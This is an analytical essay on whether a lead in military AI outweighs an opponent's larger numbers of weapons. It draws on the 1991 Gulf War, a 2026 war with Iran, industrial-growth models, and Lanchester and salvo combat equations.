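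AI may not need to be superhuman to find a shared software flaw, as long as it finds the flaw before the rival's AI does. The more ambitious weapons Aschenbrenner describes, such as sensors that locate the quietest nuclear submarines, probably require far better engineering than humans can manage. Even superhuman AI couldn't build such a sensor if the sea masks the signal too well for any sensor to detect it.

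### Choosing when and where to fight

A smaller force can win if it outnumbers its opponent where the fighting happens. Suppose a defender has 900 interceptors spread evenly over nine ports, and an attacker has 300 missiles. If the attacker fires them all at one port, it has three missiles for every interceptor there, despite having a third as many weapons overall. Better AI could help the attacker choose the port whose loss would hurt the defender most, and convince the defender that the attack was coming somewhere else.

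This requires better planning than the opponent's, not a fixed level of ability. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that real-time decision-making may matter even more than next-generation weapons. The defender in the example would lose its port because it couldn't move its interceptors in time. If its AI were nearly as good as the attacker's, it might notice the preparations or conceal its interceptors' locations. It could also fire back with its own missiles, which the attacker's good planning would do little to stop. The RAND study of the four competitions also pointed out that a planner cannot analyse information it does not have.

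The leader could also avoid war while its rival has the larger arsenal and wait until its own new weapons are ready. But the rival may prefer to fight early. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if states can see early on that an AI project will bring a decisive advantage, they can use force or threats to stop it. Waiting is safe for the leader only if its rival doesn't see the danger or can't act on it.

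### Factories that build factories

If AI can also run industry, the leader in AI may not have fewer weapons for long. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to give it more weapons as well as better ones, including millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

Davidson and Hadshar describe a scenario in which AI would first direct human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones and advising each one. Robots would then replace the workers, until factories full of robots could build more such factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this "industrial explosion" to start later than the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, but producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. They think the leader in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage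 if the process is fast enough.

The robots would have to replace human labour, which does not take superhuman strategy or science. So a rival with merely adequate AI might be able to build them too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation that also published *The Industrial Explosion*, sets out a simple model of what could follow. If output can create more labour, and more labour more output, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones:

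$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start, $t$ is time and $k$ sets the speed of growth. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and $k$ is 0.01, the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years and 51 times after 49 years. If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would stay twice the size of the smaller.

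In this equation, the country that starts with the larger economy pulls away, and AI quality is not a variable. If the rival has more factories and gets the same robots, the growth that should make its advantage in mass temporary could instead make it overwhelming. Forethought thinks an AI lead could plausibly lift the United States from about a quarter of world output to more than half before this matters. But that is an extra assumption, and people at Forethought also take the opposite outcome seriously. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the one for industrial dominance.

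Other countries may also copy the leader's technology. Forethought expects companies in the leading country to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there. American AI might then teach German workers to build robots in German factories. A buyer could also take a robot or chip apart to learn how it works. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

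A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems did the research. No human would know the important details, so a rival could not get them by recruiting human spies. This argument applies better to leaks from laboratories than to exported robots. The commenter also assumes that the leader has a sizeable head start and that the rest of the world neither attacks it nor imposes a very strong embargo.

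Industry might not speed up this much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including production bottlenecks and regulation, and tentatively finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. The questions it leaves open include physical bottlenecks in production.

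### What a decisive advantage requires

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence. To criticise the argument for racing, they ask what would have to be true for superintelligence to give the first state that develops it a decisive military advantage. Their first condition is that it brings an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If the gains were gradual, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level. Military power could then keep compounding without giving any state a decisive advantage.

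The second condition is that the leader can defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Aschenbrenner believes it could, by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with millions of mouse-sized drones, and building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. It would have to be very sure of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worth the risk:

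$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, $D$ is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and $I$ can stand for the cost of the attempt. Ignoring $I$, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth at least $D$. With a 90 per cent chance, victory must be worth at least a ninth of $D$, and with a 99 per cent chance, at least one ninety-ninth. If retaliation would destroy most of a country's cities, even one ninety-ninth of $D$ is a high threshold for a victory the country could do without.

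For the race to AGI, the same paper instead assumes that a leader whose AGI obeys it would dominate the second state so completely that retaliation would be impossible. The paper's model can show how states might behave if they believed this, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true.

The country that leads in AI may not need to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent to win a war over a strait or an island, as long as neither side uses nuclear weapons. A large AI lead could therefore outweigh mass in such a war, even if Aschenbrenner is wrong that it would bring "complete dominance" over a nuclear-armed rival.

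## Wars in which quality met numbers

Both sides of the dispute cite American wars as evidence. Aschenbrenner points to the coalition's easy victory in the Gulf War of 1991, and Scharre to the drain on American interceptors in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Both wars opened with five to six weeks of heavy American bombing, but they turned out very differently.

### The Gulf War

In 1991, 795,000 troops of an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) counts 240 coalition dead, fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Israel lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, another one-sided victory. Every published forecast of coalition deaths was too high by at least a factor of three, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten.

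Biddle shows that much of the Iraqi army survived the bombing that preceded the ground attack. His evidence contradicts the common explanation that advanced aircraft had already destroyed the army or its will to fight. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived, and the elite Republican Guard had lost less than a quarter of its tanks. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Guard fought. By Biddle's most cautious estimate, 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

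The war is an imperfect test of quality against mass because the coalition also outnumbered the Iraqis overall. In several battles, though, the attackers had no advantage in numbers. In the best documented of these, the Battle of 73 Easting, an American unit of nine tanks and 12 Bradleys (lighter armoured vehicles) hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes during a sandstorm on 26 February. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 and lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire.

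Biddle doubts that technology alone explains the result, although the American tanks had thermal sights that could see through the sand and guns that could kill from more than two kilometres away. The US Marines fought mainly with 1960s tanks that had no thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American tanks almost always lost mock battles to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated T-72s, the Soviet tanks the Guard used at 73 Easting.

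Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes allowed the technology to be effective. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground, but the Guard piled loose sand around its tanks, which made them visible from thousands of metres away and gave no protection. American crews saw their shells pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. Iraqi observation posts also sent no warning, and the local commander did not take their silence as a sign of attack. After weeks of bombing, many Iraqi crews assumed that the first explosions came from aircraft and left their tanks for shelters.

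### Refighting 73 Easting

Researchers had reconstructed every vehicle's movements at 73 Easting minute by minute, so they could simulate the battle under different conditions. Biddle reports runs that correct two Iraqi errors, poor positions and a lack of warning. Other runs remove the Americans' thermal sights, their control of the air or their tight formation.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
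|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
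| Both, but with a strung-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | more than 25 |

In the run that matches the real battle, the Americans destroyed 86 vehicles and lost two, an exchange ratio of 43. In a run with the same weapons but in which the Iraqis made neither error, the Americans lost over 70 per cent of their force and destroyed only about 30 vehicles, an exchange ratio of roughly 0.6.

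The simulation also shows how a good position defeats a thermal sight, which cannot detect a tank that sits fully below ground level. The tank's crew raise it to fire only when they spot a target themselves, which in a sandstorm happens at close range. The two sides then start shooting at about the same distance, so the Americans' ability to see further gives them little advantage.

Biddle concludes that technology and skill multiply each other's effects. Better weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but may change little in a war between two skilled ones. If he is right, the military return to quality depends heavily on the opponent's competence.

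Adequate AI might supply some of that competence. Software could warn a brigade that an observation post has stopped reporting or that its tanks are visible from the air. It could also adjust artillery fire onto moving vehicles, which the Iraqis could not do. Probably none of this needs a frontier model. An army that used such software well would make fewer of the mistakes that expose it to superior weapons, so its numbers would matter more. This is some of the best historical support for the view that military returns to better AI level off.

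The same runs also suggest that an adequate level may be hard to reach. Correcting only one of the two Iraqi errors barely helped, and the Americans still lost no more than five vehicles. Biddle finds that better technology on the attacker's side leaves a defender less room for error. The standard for adequate AI would therefore rise as the leader's weapons improved, and AI that prevented nine mistakes in ten might not be enough. Software also cannot do the digging or make frightened soldiers stay in their tanks. A leader with much better AI might also exploit habits that no army today recognises as mistakes.

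Biddle's simulations have limits, which he partly acknowledges. The American plan stays the same when the Iraqi defence improves, whereas a real commander might have stopped to shell the dug-in tanks or gone around them. He also reports no run that removes the Americans' technology while the Iraqis make neither error. The runs therefore show that technology did not bring victory with few losses over a competent defender, but not how much it still helped. They are not enough to establish Biddle's suggestion that new weapons change little between equally skilled armies.

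Biddle's argument still weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison between a lead in superintelligence and the coalition's lead over Iraq. He argues that the coalition's technology produced a rout because the Iraqis fought badly, so a rival whose AI kept it from fighting badly could expect to do much better. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would improve the leader's skill as well as its weapons. The runs suggest that this skill matters, since a careless American formation raised losses more than tenfold. But a more skilful attack would not by itself make a well-hidden tank visible.

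### The F-15's record

The F-15 fighter's record in air combat is even more lopsided. Boeing and the US Air Force credit it with 104 victories and no losses, according to Warrior Maven's *104 to 0*. *Airframe*, in the air force's Airman Magazine, gives 101 victories. Opposing air forces have claimed to have shot down nearly a dozen F-15s, but no kill by an enemy aircraft has been confirmed. In 1982, a Syrian MiG-21 hit an Israeli F-15 with a missile, but the pilot landed the plane and Israel repaired it.

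About three quarters of the F-15's 104 victories came against two air forces, Syria's and Iraq's. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists 41 Syrian fighters shot down over Lebanon in 1982, and Spangdahlem Air Base's *Air Park* credits the F-15 with 36 victories in the Gulf War. The Iraqi losses included capable MiG-29s, but also much older MiG-21s and transport planes, according to MiGFlug's *The F-15's Perfect Record*. The F-15 has not fought a long war against an air force with comparable aircraft and pilots, so its record, like the coalition's victory on the ground, does not show how much of the success came from better machines, better crews or weaker opponents.

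Numbers can stop mattering within a particular kind of fight. If Syria had sent twice as many fighter jets against the same opponents in 1982, it might have lost twice as many. For returns to better AI to compound, AI would have to produce this kind of advantage in many more areas of war, and against an opponent that also has good AI.

A weaker side can also avoid that kind of fight. The F-15's score counts only losses in the air, but an enemy that cannot win there can fire missiles at the airfields.

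### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and bombed it until a ceasefire on 8 April. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) reports that American forces alone struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said they had destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defences and sunk more than 90 per cent of its regular fleet. He said they and their partners had also attacked about 90 per cent of its weapons factories, including every factory that made Shahed drones. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth called Iran's missile programme "functionally destroyed".

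Iran responded with mass, launching 735 ballistic missiles, 25 cruise missiles and 1,745 drones in the first five days, according to Gulf News' *Iran's barrage was supposed to wreak havoc in Mideast* (2026). Its fire then fell sharply. Fox News reported that the White House claimed a drop of roughly 90 per cent. Figures from Janes, the defence publisher, partly support this, showing that the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day but only about nine a day from the third day on.

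The figures from the Emirates also show no further decline by 17 March, despite two more weeks of bombing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites data from the conflict monitor ACLED in which Iranian strikes fell from almost 100 on 1 March to an average of about 30 a day. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s operational momentum contradicts US claims of capacity loss* (2026) reports that Iran fired 200 missiles at Israel in the week before 1 April. That week was about a fifth of the war up to then, but it accounted for 31 per cent of all the missiles Iran had fired at Israel. Iran could still fire when the ceasefire came. The early drop could mean that bombing had destroyed launchers, that Iran was saving missiles for a longer war, or both.

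The defenders stopped most of what Iran fired, but they used many interceptors to do it. The research institute CSIS estimated in April that the United States had used 1,060 to 1,430 of its 2,330 Patriot interceptors in 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). At about $3.9 million each, they cost between $4 billion and $5.6 billion, and a replacement takes about three and a half years to arrive. By late July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS put the remaining stock at 759 to 827, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

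These outside estimates of secret stocks can change a great deal. In April, according to Responsible Statecraft, CSIS thought the United States might have used up to 290 of its 360 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. That would have left as few as 70. In July, CSIS estimated a prewar stock of 452, with 234 to 278 remaining.

Iranian attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not diminish American and coalition operations, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, a July assessment for CSIS. A column on NDTV describes the loss rate of American and Israeli aircraft over Iran as very low, but adds that an Iranian missile destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar plane, one of only 16 in the American fleet, at a Gulf air base. Thirteen American service members had died by 8 April, according to IANS's *13,000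 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026).

Park thinks the main danger lies in a future war with China, for which the United States now has fewer interceptors. He writes that there are no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. Cheap interceptor drones of the kind Scharre recommends could save Patriots that would otherwise be fired at Shaheds, but they would not stop ballistic missiles. Iran's more expensive weapons may therefore have done as much as its cheap drones to deplete the best American defences.

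### What each side achieved against the other

Iran did not come close to winning. It lost its leader, most of its fleet and much of its industry, and it could not keep American aircraft out of its skies. But Business Standard's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026) lists the American aims as destroying Iran's missile arsenal, eliminating its navy and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and by November the nuclear dispute was still unsettled. The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* reports that attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil, reached a record high in October. Iran had denied its enemies a complete victory and escaped domination, although its losses were far heavier than theirs.

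This fits the weaker form of the saturation case, in which mass lets a state hold out without winning. But the war is a poor test of adequate AI plus mass, because the United States and Israel had far more of most weapons than Iran, as well as better ones. Iran's narrower advantage was that it could launch missiles and drones faster than its opponents could replace interceptors. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates its crew set before launch, so its contribution shows what cheap, accurate weapons can do with very little AI.

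It is hard to say how much AI-assisted targeting helped the Americans. Systems like those Frenkel and her colleagues described would probably have helped most with targets that appeared at short notice. Caine said that American forces struck 4,000 targets that emerged after the aircraft had taken off, more than 100 a day. But his figures do not separate AI's contribution from that of human analysts, better sensors or a large number of aircraft. Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026) reports that American forces struck 12,300 targets and flew 13,000 combat flights in the first month. Ships and ground-based launchers hit some of those targets and many flights had other jobs, so these totals give only a rough idea of how many targets each flight struck. Still, finding targets faster helps only while there are enough aircraft and bombs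 to strike them.

The missiles and drones that Iran kept firing are also ambiguous evidence. Better AI would have brought large gains if closer analysis of existing images and signals would have revealed the launch sites, but almost none if Iran had hidden them where no American sensor could detect them. We can't tell which was the case from the number of targets the Americans found.

Another explanation for Iran's survival, which has little to do with AI or mass, is that no ground campaign like the one in 1991 followed the bombing in 2026. The Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* (2026) argues that bombing alone rarely wins wars, because survivors start repairing the damage unless ground troops arrive first. In 1991, about half of Iraq's tanks in the war zone survived the bombing, and coalition ground forces then destroyed many of them. Had the coalition stopped after the bombing,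 Iraq might have kept Kuwait, and people might now cite that war as proof that quality is not decisive.

Politics and geography also helped Iran. A few mines or drones can frighten tankers out of a narrow strait, so Iran did not need to match the American fleet. American voters disliked the war and its effect on energy prices, and President Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November. A state that believed its survival was at stake would probably have endured more. Governments on both sides had reasons to exaggerate their successes and hide damage, so early judgements are less certain.

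### Statistics from many wars

Individual wars can mislead, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many of them. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle found that having the larger population, army, economy or defence budget predicted victory in modern wars not much better than a coin toss. This finding counts against the view that mass prevails by itself. But states tend to avoid wars they expect to lose, and a small state that does fight a large one often has some other advantage, such as a strong ally or better troops. The wars that happen can therefore make numbers look less important than they are.

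Michael Beckley, in a 2010 article on economic development and military effectiveness, argued that material resources still matter if measured differently. He found that armies from more developed economies (those with higher income per person) usually fought better soldier for soldier. Developed economies supply educated recruits, good maintenance and competent administration as well as better weapons, so the finding only appears to favour quality in general. It cannot show which of these advantages an army would gain by acquiring better AI, or whether AI could replace the ones it lacks.

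### How far the comparison with AI goes

In these wars, the side with better weapons usually had better-trained people too, because both require money and capable institutions. AI could weaken that link. The Republican Guard could not have acquired the habits of a Western army in a few weeks, but a poorly trained army might copy software that substitutes for some of that training. The side with better AI could also improve its own skill this way, though it would gain less if its forces were already excellent. The closest existing evidence comes from guidance software for novice drone pilots in Ukraine, which replaces one skill of one soldier. It is much less clear that software can provide the coordination an army needs among thousands of people under fire.

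New weapons have also sometimes made old stocks obsolete, as AI would in the compounding case. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so superior that it made all existing battleships obsolete, as the NDTV column recounts. The design itself did not give Britain lasting dominance, because Germany began building ships of the new type too, and the two countries were soon competing in numbers again. Britain won that contest by spending far more on its navy than Germany, which was also paying for a huge army, could afford.

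The leap in quality led back to a contest of mass only because Germany could understand the new design and build it before war came. A superhuman AI might produce designs that a rival could not copy in time, or produce several generations of designs before the rival had finished building the first. No side in these wars had engineers far beyond human ability, so the wars offer little evidence about a lead that large. They are more useful for judging smaller leads, such as the one between the United States and China today. A future war in which a poorly trained army with good software held its ground against a better-equipped one would be particularly informative, since it would suggest that AI can supply the competence that Iraq lacked in 1991.

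## What combat models say the dispute turns on

In the wars of 1991 and 2026, one side had better weapons, better crews and more of almost everything, so it is hard to tell how much each advantage contributed. A combat model separates them by giving each its own number. Such models are poor at forecasting wars but more useful for working out how large a lead in quality must be to offset a given shortage of weapons, and which assumptions change the answer.

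### Lanchester's two laws

The best-known combat models come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wanted to describe air combat during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the main result in a few lines. Suppose a small, advanced force has $Q$ units and a larger, simpler force has $M$ units. Each advanced unit destroys $q$ enemy units per hour, and each simple unit destroys $m$. Every unit on both sides can find a target and aim at it. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

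$$\frac{dM}{dt} = -qQ, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = -mM$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, which leaves $mM\,dM = qQ\,dQ$. Integrating both sides gives:

$$mM^2 - qQ^2 = \text{constant}$$

If this difference is positive at the start, it stays positive throughout the battle, so only the advanced force can fall to zero. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name. Numbers count twice because a force with twice as many units inflicts losses twice as fast and has twice as many units to lose.

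Lanchester's linear law applies when neither side can aim. Artillery crews, for example, may know only roughly where the enemy is and fire into the whole area. Their shells hit more often if the area holds more targets, so a larger force also takes more hits:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = -qQM, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = -mMQ$$

Here $q$ and $m$ also depend on how widely each side spreads out. Dividing again gives $m\,dM = q\,dQ$, so $mM - qQ$ stays constant, and a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, rather than times its numbers squared. The linear law also describes a series of duels, in which extra units must wait to fight.

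The RAND calculation in which 950 simple aircraft beat 300 advanced ones uses the square law. According to ScienceBlog, each advanced aircraft is nine times as lethal as a simple one. The advanced force's strength is therefore 9 × 300², or 810,000, against 950², or 902,500, for the simple force. The square root of the difference, 92,500, is the number of simple aircraft that survive, about 304. The simple force loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300.

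In this battle, the advanced aircraft kill only about 2.2 enemies for each one lost, because more than three times as many aircraft are shooting at them. ScienceBlog describes them as killing nine for each one lost, which is a different assumption. At that rate, 300 of them could destroy 2,700 opponents, and the larger force would run out first. This happens under the linear law, where the advanced force wins with about 194 aircraft left. With the same aircraft in the same numbers, which side wins depends on whether everyone can fight at once.

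The gap between the two laws widens as the larger force's numerical advantage grows. The table shows how many times as effective as an enemy unit each unit of the smaller force must be for the two sides to be evenly matched.

| Enemy's advantage in numbers | Effectiveness needed, square law | Effectiveness needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 to 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 30 to 1 | 900 | 30 |

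At exactly these values the two forces wipe each other out, so the smaller force needs slightly more to win. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) makes this point for a force facing twice its numbers.

The square law also implies a kind of diminishing return. A force that becomes 100 times as effective can face only ten times as many enemies as before, compared with 100 times as many under the linear law. Each further gain in effectiveness still helps, but a rival can cancel it with a smaller percentage increase in numbers.

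### RAND's ceiling and the price of a fighter

Burdette and his co-authors at RAND apply the square law to the Me 262, the German jet fighter on which they base their suggested ceiling on quality. According to ScienceBlog, they estimate that it was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, that means three Mustangs per jet would have matched it.

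The Me 262 is weak evidence that returns to better technology level off. *The Coming of the German Jets*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Germany's conventional fighters were outnumbered six or eight to one by April 1944. Under the square law, a side outnumbered six to one needs aircraft 36 times as effective as the enemy's to break even, so a jet four times as lethal as the Me 262 would only have broken even. Germany could therefore have lost the air war whether or not a much better fighter was possible.

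Other estimates of quality are higher. *Geek of the week*, in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, discusses an earlier RAND analysis of an air war with China in which American aircraft had a 27 to 1 advantage in quality. The F-15's record in air combat is even more lopsided, although it came mostly against weak air forces. Numbers still matter at 27 to 1. Under the square law, 300 such aircraft could match about 1,560 opponents, compared with 900 at nine to one. *Geek of the week* therefore advises China to come close enough to American quality for its larger numbers to make up the difference.

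Whether a country can afford those numbers depends on price. Burdette and his co-authors estimate that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. With equal spending, the side buying robotic fighters gets 4.7 for every J-20. To break even, each J-20 must be about 22 times as effective as a robotic fighter under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. RAND's suggested ceiling of nine lies between the two. So even if the ceiling and the prices are both right, the better purchase depends on which law describes the fighting.

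The prices are uncertain too. *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance*, a CSBA report (Sharp 2025), gives the US Air Force's target price for its planned robotic wingmen as $10 million to $30 million. An F-35 costs roughly $80 million, enough to buy eight wingmen at the lower price but fewer than three at the higher one. Under the square law, to match the wingmen its price would buy, an F-35 would have to be 64 times as effective as one wingman at $10 million each, or about seven times as effective at $30 million. A ninefold advantage would be enough if wingmen cost $30 million, but far too small if they cost $10 million.

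Sharp warns that wingmen that can stay near enemy forces might cost much more than the targets, because they would need better sensors and data links and would have to be harder to detect. Prices could also turn out lower than planners expect. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, an analysis of rising fighter costs, notes that NASA's cost model predicted $4 billion for developing the Falcon 9 rocket, more than ten times what SpaceX spent.

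### When a large force cannot all fight

The square law assumes that all 950 aircraft can shoot from the start. In practice, a large force may not have room for all its aircraft to engage at once. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that concentrating forces helps only until there is no room for more. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) gives equations in which forces follow the square law while they are small and approach the linear law once they are too large for everyone to engage.

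Aircraft also need bases, and those on the ground don't add to the number in the battle. Sharp models 500 American wingmen flying to Taiwan from as many as 25 sites in Japan and the Philippines. The number of flights they can make in a day depends on the distance and on how long they stay over the target. He does not model the fighting itself.

Under MacKay's formula for a divided force, an enemy that fights in $N$ equal groups, one after another, has $1/N$ of the strength it would have had fighting all at once. Suppose the 950 simple aircraft arrive in two waves of 475. Their combined strength falls from 902,500 to 451,250, and the 300 advanced aircraft win with about 200 left, even though neither side's weapons have changed.

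Mixing good and cheap weapons can also reverse the result. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its average effectiveness times the square of its total number. If the side with 300 advanced aircraft adds 31 simple ones, its average effectiveness drops from 9 to about 8.25, but its strength rises to about 904,000, slightly more than that of the opposing 950. To get the same result with advanced aircraft alone, it would need 17 more. If an advanced aircraft costs 4.7 times as much as a simple one, the 31 simple aircraft would cost less than half as much as the 17 advanced ones.

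The simple aircraft are so useful here because they draw fire away from the better ones. MacKay's formula assumes the enemy spreads its fire evenly over both types. An enemy whose AI could pick out the advanced aircraft would do better to shoot at those first, so the value of cheap weapons can depend on the enemy's AI.

### Missiles, interceptors and magazines

Neither of Lanchester's laws includes shooting down the enemy's shots. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, proposed a different model for ships that fire missiles at each other. U.S. Naval Institute (1991) describes its basic idea as pulses of combat power, in place of the steady attrition of a gun battle. The number of ships put out of action by one salvo is:

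$$\text{losses} = \frac{\text{accurate missiles fired} - \text{missiles intercepted}}{\text{hits needed to put one ship out of action}}$$

Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships. Suppose 500 missiles approach a fleet of 50 ships, and two hits put a ship out of action. If each ship can stop eight missiles, the fleet stops 400, and the other 100 put all 50 ships out of action. If each can stop nine, 50 missiles get through and the fleet loses 25 ships. If each can stop ten, no missiles get through and the fleet loses no ships.

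Raising each ship's defences by a quarter has turned total defeat into a battle without losses. In Lanchester's models, the same improvement would raise strength by only a quarter. But the attacker can cancel the improvement by firing 600 missiles, a fifth more than before. When a salvo is about as large as the defences can stop, a small gain in either quality or mass can decide the battle. When the salvo is much larger or smaller, neither gain makes much difference. For example, going from ten interceptions per ship to 12 would add nothing against a salvo of 200, since every missile would fail anyway.

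Good defences can therefore stop a large number of missiles, but only until the defenders run out of interceptors. Suppose each ship carries 30 interceptors and uses one for every missile it stops. The fleet can then stop 1,500 missiles, or three salvos of 500, without taking any damage, but an attacker with 1,600 can put the whole fleet out of action. AI that lets each ship stop 20 missiles at once instead of ten would protect the fleet against bigger salvos, but it would still run out of interceptors after 1,500 missiles.

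AI could make ships' stock of interceptors last longer by recognising decoys, so that none are wasted on them, or by finding the launchers before they fire. Jamming uses no interceptors, so it could avoid the limit altogether. Otherwise, the side that can keep replacing what it fires wins. The war with Iran drained American stocks in the same way.

Hughes concludes that numbers are the most consistently valuable attribute a fleet can have. If one side has twice as many ships, each of the other side's ships needs twice the striking power, twice the staying power (the number of hits it can take and still fight) and twice the defences for the two fleets to be equal. Better software can improve a ship's aim and defences, but it can't do much to strengthen its hull.

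Firing first can still outweigh numbers. For example, a fleet of ten ships might meet a fleet of eight of the same type. Each ship fires eight accurate missiles, stops four incoming ones and is out of action after four hits. If both fleets fire together, the larger one loses six ships and destroys all eight of its opponents. If the smaller fleet finds its enemy and fires first, it puts six of the ten ships out of action. The four survivors can fire only 32 missiles, all of which the eight ships can stop, so the smaller fleet wins without losing a ship.

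Hughes calls such conditions unstable because the stronger side may not win. He finds that this risk grows as striking power increases relative to the ability to survive. If AI improves attack more than defence on both sides, finding the enemy first will matter more, and a large arsenal will be a less reliable guarantee of victory.

### The models' record

Lanchester's equations do not fit historical battles well. MacKay reports poor fits for the tank battle of Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. Air combat in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War did not follow the square law either, although Lanchester had air combat in mind. MacKay suspects that the battles with good records tend to be series of small engagements, whereas the model describes one continuous mêlée.

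Researchers have also used battle data to estimate the power to which numbers should be raised. MacKay cites one set of values, from Dean Hartley's analysis of many battles, that implies a power of about 0.7, lower than in either of Lanchester's laws. A force facing ten times its numbers would then need to be only about five times as effective. But other analyses have found very different values, so MacKay doubts that such models can predict any particular battle. A low power may also partly reflect which battles smaller forces choose to fight, since they have good reason to fight only where the ground favours them.

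Hughes is equally modest about naval models, citing a study by T. R. Beall which found that a simple model can reproduce a past sea battle if the analyst knows which ships fought, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Without that knowledge, no model can, however detailed. In *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, Armstrong adds chance to Hughes's equations and warns against relying on average losses alone. For example, if a fleet's defences have an even chance of working perfectly or failing completely, its average loss is half its ships, even though in any one battle it loses all of them or none.

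The models also hold fixed much of what AI might change. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that Lanchester's basic model has no reinforcements, and lists intelligence, errors of judgement and equipment failures among the factors that can profoundly influence a battle. The models also assume that neither side invents anything during the fighting. Lanchester's laws are therefore a reasonable guide to how numbers and effectiveness trade off in a single battle, but they cannot show whether superhuman AI would change that trade-off.

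### Four cruxes

Each of these gaps, and each term in the equations, is a place where the saturation and compounding cases can disagree. Most of the dispute comes down to four questions:

1. How much more effective can better AI make each weapon?
2. How far can better planning make up for having fewer weapons?
3. Can AI design weapons that numbers cannot answer?
4. Which closes first, the gap in AI or the gap in hardware?

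In Lanchester's laws, the effectiveness of one side's weapons matters only relative to the other's, so the smaller force is no better off if both sides' weapons become ten times as effective. Under the square law, if the side with better AI faces an enemy with ten times as many weapons, each of its own must be 100 times as effective as the enemy's to match it. Greater accuracy alone cannot achieve this, since the best-guided drones already hit most of their targets. The side with better AI would also need large gains in speed, range, survival or other aspects of finding and destroying a target.

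Planning matters because it can change how much of the enemy's force fights at once. With equal weapons, a side outnumbered ten to one would have to split the enemy into more than 100 groups and defeat them one at a time, which is unrealistic. If its weapons were nine times as effective, 12 groups would be enough. Better planning and better weapons therefore multiply each other's effects. The enemy's own AI might prevent this by keeping its forces together, and if it can do that, it doesn't need to plan brilliantly.

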